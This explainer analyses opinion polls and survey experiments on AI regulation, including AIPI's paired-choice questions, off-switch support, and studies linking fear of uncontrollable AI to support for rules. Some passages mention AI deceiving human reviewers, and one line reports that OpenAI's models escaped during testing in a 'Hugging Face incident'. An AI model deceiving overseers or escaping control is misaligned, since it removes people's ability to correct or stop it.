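Most questions made voters choose between two policies. Mandatory standards would require companies to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including guardrails to stop people from making bioweapons with AI and AI from evading human control. Under no regulation, users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. A ban would prohibit systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

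| Option A | Option B | Chose A | Chose B | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards | Ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
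| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

Voters preferred mandatory standards to a ban, and a ban to no regulation. Support for a ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards, so no single figure shows how many Americans want one. Many of the 63% were probably rejecting a lack of regulation rather than asking for a halt to AI development.

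The data centre questions show this most clearly, because the wording of the ban stayed the same. When the alternative included guardrails, support for the ban fell by 19 points and the "not sure" group shrank by 7, so the share willing to allow a data centre rose by 26. The guardrails applied to the AI systems running in the building and would not have affected electricity or water use, the most common complaints in Quinnipiac's March poll. Some opposition to data centres may therefore be opposition to AI, or people may find any promise of rules reassuring. The guardrail option also included job protections such as retraining, which could have won over voters who weren't thinking about safety.

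### Statements that are hard to reject

AIPI got its highest figures by asking voters whether they agreed with a statement. Voters agreed by 86% to 6% that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it.

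Agree/disagree questions can inflate support, and these statements were especially easy to accept. The one about Congress combined a belief about risk with a demand for action, so voters who agreed with only one part could not answer accurately. The off switch seemed to have no drawbacks, and AIPI did not tell voters how it would work. Its report describes three possibilities: restricting the specialised chips that AI runs on, cutting off access to a model, or shutting down a data centre's power and network. Any of these could disrupt businesses that depend on AI.

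In the survey, 82% agreed with a rule against building smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it. Only 21% chose a similar policy, a ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe, over mandatory standards. The policies are not identical, since a system could be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans, but much of the 61-point gap is probably because the first question offered no alternative.

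AIPI also wants stronger rules for advanced AI, so it has an interest in the result. Its wording may favour safeguards, because few people will oppose preventing bioweapons. AIPI did try to pair each option with the strongest objection to it, and some questions mentioned drawbacks such as slower innovation. In 2023 it also had YouGov repeat a set of its questions, with similar results. But YouGov used the same wording, so the repeat tested AIPI's panel and could not have shown whether the questions were slanted.

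Across eight differently worded questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation. That range reflects opinion better than the 86% support for an off switch. Younger voters were less supportive, with 50% of those aged 18 to 34 preferring required review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters.

### What other pollsters find

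Pollsters with no policy aims get similarly high figures. In September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. It also found that 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. AIPI's aims are therefore unlikely to be the main reason its polls find large majorities.

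Quinnipiac did mention a drawback, slower development, but not everyone would see it as one. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held that view in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from a probability panel, conducted from 24 to 28 September. Most of them would presumably welcome slower development. A tougher question would set regulation against something they want, such as new medicines or cheaper services.

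The AP-NORC poll also found that about eight in ten adults thought keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. About as many wanted the government to prioritise protecting American workers. Because respondents could rate every goal as important, these answers don't show which goal they would give up.

Few people want to stop AI altogether if they can choose to slow it down. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. These results fit AIPI's finding that most voters prefer standards to a ban.

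Democrats and Republicans agree more about safety measures than about the pace of AI development. In AIPI's survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted an off switch, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But 76% of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. Some Republicans who are comfortable with the pace may still want an off switch.

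In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of people in Britain said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. People who want rules for this reason could be uneasy about AI's mistakes, its power or the companies that sell it without being hostile to AI itself, and a law could make them more willing to use it.

### When safety competes with innovation

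A smaller majority favored safety in an experiment that asked people to weigh it against innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

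Across all seven countries, people were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed for safety. The other two features, government authority and international scope, each added about 3 points.

The 12.5 points understate how often safety won a direct contest. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so that feature could not affect the choice. In the other 57%, the share choosing safety was about:

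50% + (12.5 ÷ 2) ÷ 0.57 ≈ 61%

| Country | Effect of aiming for safety, in points | Share choosing safety over innovation |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 69% |
| Germany | 21.0 | 68% |
| United States | 16.8 | 65% |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 62% |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 58% |
| India | 3.0 | 53% |
| China | 1.3 | 51% |

The effects in India and China could be due to chance. In the United States, 65% to 35% is a clear majority, but a much smaller one than in AIPI's poll, where voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. Part of the difference comes from inattention, since 43.5% of the Americans failed a demanding attention check and careless answers pull the result towards 50%. The experiment also had no "not sure" option. But the main reason is probably that the experiment's alternative to regulation was innovation, which is more attractive than "no regulation".

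### Which fear predicts support

Three studies have examined how people who want stricter AI rules differ from people who don't. All three found that worry about AI is one of the differences, but none separated doubt about AI's competence from fear of its power.

The oldest data come from the 2023 AIMS survey (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience) of 1,099 US adults. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used it to predict support for two kinds of policy. One was slowing AI down through regulation and public campaigns. The other was banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centres that could train it, and the development of sentient AI. Their full model was:

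support = b₁ × trust in government + b₂ × trust in AI companies + b₃ × trust in AI + b₄ × perceived risk + background

The background variables included age, gender, income and politics. The researchers estimated the two equations together because people who wanted a slowdown also tended to want bans. Each coefficient below is the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a predictor, holding the other predictors constant.

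| Predictor | Slowing AI down | Banning some advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in AI | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (could be chance) |

Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support. On seven-point scales, a person who scored 1.62 points higher on perceived risk would typically score about 0.76 points higher on support for a slowdown. Adding perceived risk to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 28% to 46% for support for slowing AI down, and from 20% to 46% for support for bans.

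However, the risk score averaged answers to four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States, or future generations. Someone who expects a chatbot to give dangerous medical advice would agree with some of these, and someone who expects a machine takeover might agree with all four.

Trust in AI, averaged across chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI, comes closer to a measure of perceived competence. People who distrusted these products wanted more regulation, even compared with people who saw the same amount of risk. This counts somewhat against the reassurance reading, in which thinking AI unreliable makes people relaxed about regulating it. But people can distrust a chatbot because it makes mistakes, because it collects their data or because they think it is manipulative. The comparison also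 favours risk as a predictor, since slowdowns and bans are remedies for AI that is too powerful. Distrust might have predicted support for accuracy rules better.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), a German study, did ask directly about loss of control. It used phone interviews conducted in June 2023 with a probability sample of 1,506 people. The researchers built a Bayesian network, which maps how the answers to some questions help to predict the answers to others. In this network, the fear that AI will become uncontrollable explained 87.7% of the variation in opinions on whether the EU's planned AI rules were strict enough, but only 0.4% of the variation in opinions on whether there should be legal requirements at all.

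The first figure, 87.7%, makes fear of uncontrollable AI look more decisive than it was. It is probably a share of the variation the network could predict, which is much less than the total variation between people. In the network, 48% of people who strongly agreed that they feared uncontrollable AI thought the EU rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Based on the network's percentages, the fear accounts for only about 9% of the variation in whether people gave that answer.

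The 0.4% is so small because about 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI, which left little disagreement to explain. People who feared losing control of AI tended to want stricter rules, but people without that fear usually wanted some rules too. AI's mistakes could be one of their reasons, but the researchers had no question about competence. The closest question was whether AI would spread more misinformation, which could come from errors or from skilled propagandists. Of the people who strongly agreed that it would, 56% also strongly feared uncontrollable AI, compared with 19% of those who strongly disagreed.

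Lundgren and Tallberg also tested what predicted general support for regulating AI, again on a seven-point scale. After adjusting for country, age, education and other traits, people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as more of an opportunity. The gap between people with high and low education was about the same (0.66 points). Ideology and trust in government made no clear difference. The model explained only 15% of the variation in support, so most of the differences between people remain unexplained.

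The same survey asked how predictable AI's consequences are. The answers don't separate the two fears, because an unpredictable AI could be one that blunders or one that escapes control. People who considered AI unpredictable more often chose safety over innovation, but they were slightly less likely to say that AI requires regulation (a correlation of −0.07). Perhaps some of them doubt that anyone can regulate it.

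All three studies also show only correlations, and the experiment by Pauketat and colleagues suggests that frightening people doesn't necessarily make them want more rules.

A survey could separate the two fears by asking about each and fitting a model such as:

support = a + b × doubt about competence + c × fear of power + d × (doubt × fear)

Among people with no fear of AI's power, a negative b would mean that those who doubt its competence want less regulation, as the reassurance reading predicts, while a positive b would mean they want more. If b and c were both positive and d negative, each fear would add to support, but the second would add less for someone who already had the first. Researchers should run the model separately for each policy because the two fears require different rules.

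### Rules for errors and rules for power

Accuracy standards, liability and human review mainly address the fear that AI is incompetent. An accuracy standard could require a medical chatbot to stay below a certain error rate. Liability would make a company pay when its product causes harm, which gives it a reason to fix mistakes. Human review would require a person to check an AI's decision before it takes effect. Participants in experiments by Longoni and colleagues expected far fewer errors from an algorithm that assisted a person than from one that made the final decision.

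Those rules would do less for someone who fears AI's power. A highly capable system could meet every accuracy standard, and human review may fail if the system can deceive the reviewer or acts too fast to be checked. People with this fear have more reason to want off switches, limits on advanced systems and protection against theft or misuse.

| Policy | Fear it mainly answers | Support in AIPI's survey |
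|---|---|---|
| Accuracy standards | Incompetence | Not asked |
| Company liability for errors | Incompetence | Not asked directly |
| Human review of AI decisions | Incompetence | Not asked |
| Safety testing before release | Both | 71%, with 13% opposed |
| Formal review before release | Both | 65%, with 19% opposed |
| Guaranteed off switch | Mostly overcapability | 86%, with 6% opposed |
| Ban on more powerful AI | Overcapability | 21% or 63%, depending on the alternative |
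| Cybersecurity rules for developers | Mostly overcapability | 65% of Democrats, 71% of Republicans |

AIPI's high figures can't show that people care more about AI's power than about its mistakes, because the last column has gaps and AIPI asked mostly about policies that address the fear of overcapability. The nearest evidence on liability is that only 8% chose the option of having no regulation and leaving all responsibility for illegal activity with users, but that option covered much more than liability.

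Either fear could lead people to support off switches. Factories put emergency stop buttons on ordinary machines in case something goes wrong, and people may want one on an AI system for the same reason. A faulty program that is deleting a company's records needs stopping as urgently as one that can outwit its operators. Some of the 86% may therefore have been thinking of malfunctions.

People who don't fear advanced AI can also support limits on it. Someone who believes that AI will never be smarter than humans loses nothing by agreeing that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI without being able to control it, so the 82% who agreed could include even complete sceptics about AI's abilities.

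Testing before release has the broadest appeal because it can cover both fears. One part of a test could measure how often a model gives wrong medical advice, and another could measure whether it can help someone make a weapon or can evade its operators. But greater ability helps a model pass the first part and can make it fail the second. A weak model might seem safe to people who fear AI's power but useless to people who fear its errors. People who agree on testing may therefore disagree when regulators have to decide which results should keep a product off the market.

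The two fears also suggest different deadlines for regulators to act. A regulator could let a company release an error-prone writing assistant and order fixes later, since most mistakes would do limited harm. If the danger is that a model will escape, even testing it before public release may be too late. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models escaped while the company was still testing them.

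### Whether broad support affects politics

Most people who support AI rules do not treat them as a priority when they vote. In July 2026, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues asked 2,779 registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about (*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, 2026). Of these voters, 29% named the economy, and fewer than 4% mentioned AI.

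AI became more prominent after the September warnings, but it may have decided few votes in November. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues, including AI, immigration and health care. Even a voter's top issue doesn't always decide their vote, and lower priorities are less likely to.

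By the spring, congressional staffers had noticed voters' lack of urgency about AI. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. These were guesses about voters, but they can affect what Congress works on, because staffers have less reason to spend time on an AI law if they expect no reward for it.

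Saying yes to a pollster also takes much less effort than acting. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, most people who said they would sign a petition didn't sign it when they had the chance. Companies that object to a rule, by contrast, can pay people to oppose it full-time.

Many Americans also distrust the politicians who would write the rules. Daniller and colleagues found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest share for any of the 12 policy areas they asked about, followed by 33% for the budget deficit. 25% had a favourable view of Congress. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 39% said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, and 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with it.

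This distrust doesn't seem to make people prefer self-regulation, perhaps because they distrust AI companies as well. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. Among the voters AIPI polled, 62% wanted the government to lead on safety standards, while 24% wanted companies to. Most were also unwilling to wait for Congress. Half would let states regulate AI until a federal law passes, another 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 16% would bar states from regulating it.

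The preference for government may be weaker than AIPI's figures suggest. When Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment compared whole proposals, they favored government authority over technology firms by only about 52% to 48%. Most of them evidently paid more attention to what the rules were for than to who would write them.

Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted the government to regulate AI were more supportive of slowdowns and bans, after accounting for other attitudes. But the measure of trust also included whether people thought the government had the power to regulate AI. When the researchers used only the question about trust, its coefficients fell to 0.08 for both policies. Doubts about whether regulation can work may therefore reduce support more than a general dislike of politicians does.

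Influential people may put less weight on AI safety than the wider public does. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs with people who had none of these. Aiming for safety raised a proposal's appeal by 8.5 points less in the first group. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. Still, if legislators hear mostly from people in that group, they may underestimate how much the public prefers safety to innovation.

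Public support for AI regulation can help a law pass even when voters give the issue low priority, because few will punish a politician for backing it. Neither party has a clear advantage on AI, so either could try to win over the half of the public that agrees with neither. Broad support also makes it somewhat easier for legislators to resist companies' objections. But it gives them little guidance on details, since a voter who wants "guardrails" may be worried about a chatbot that invents court cases or one that hacks its way out of a laboratory.
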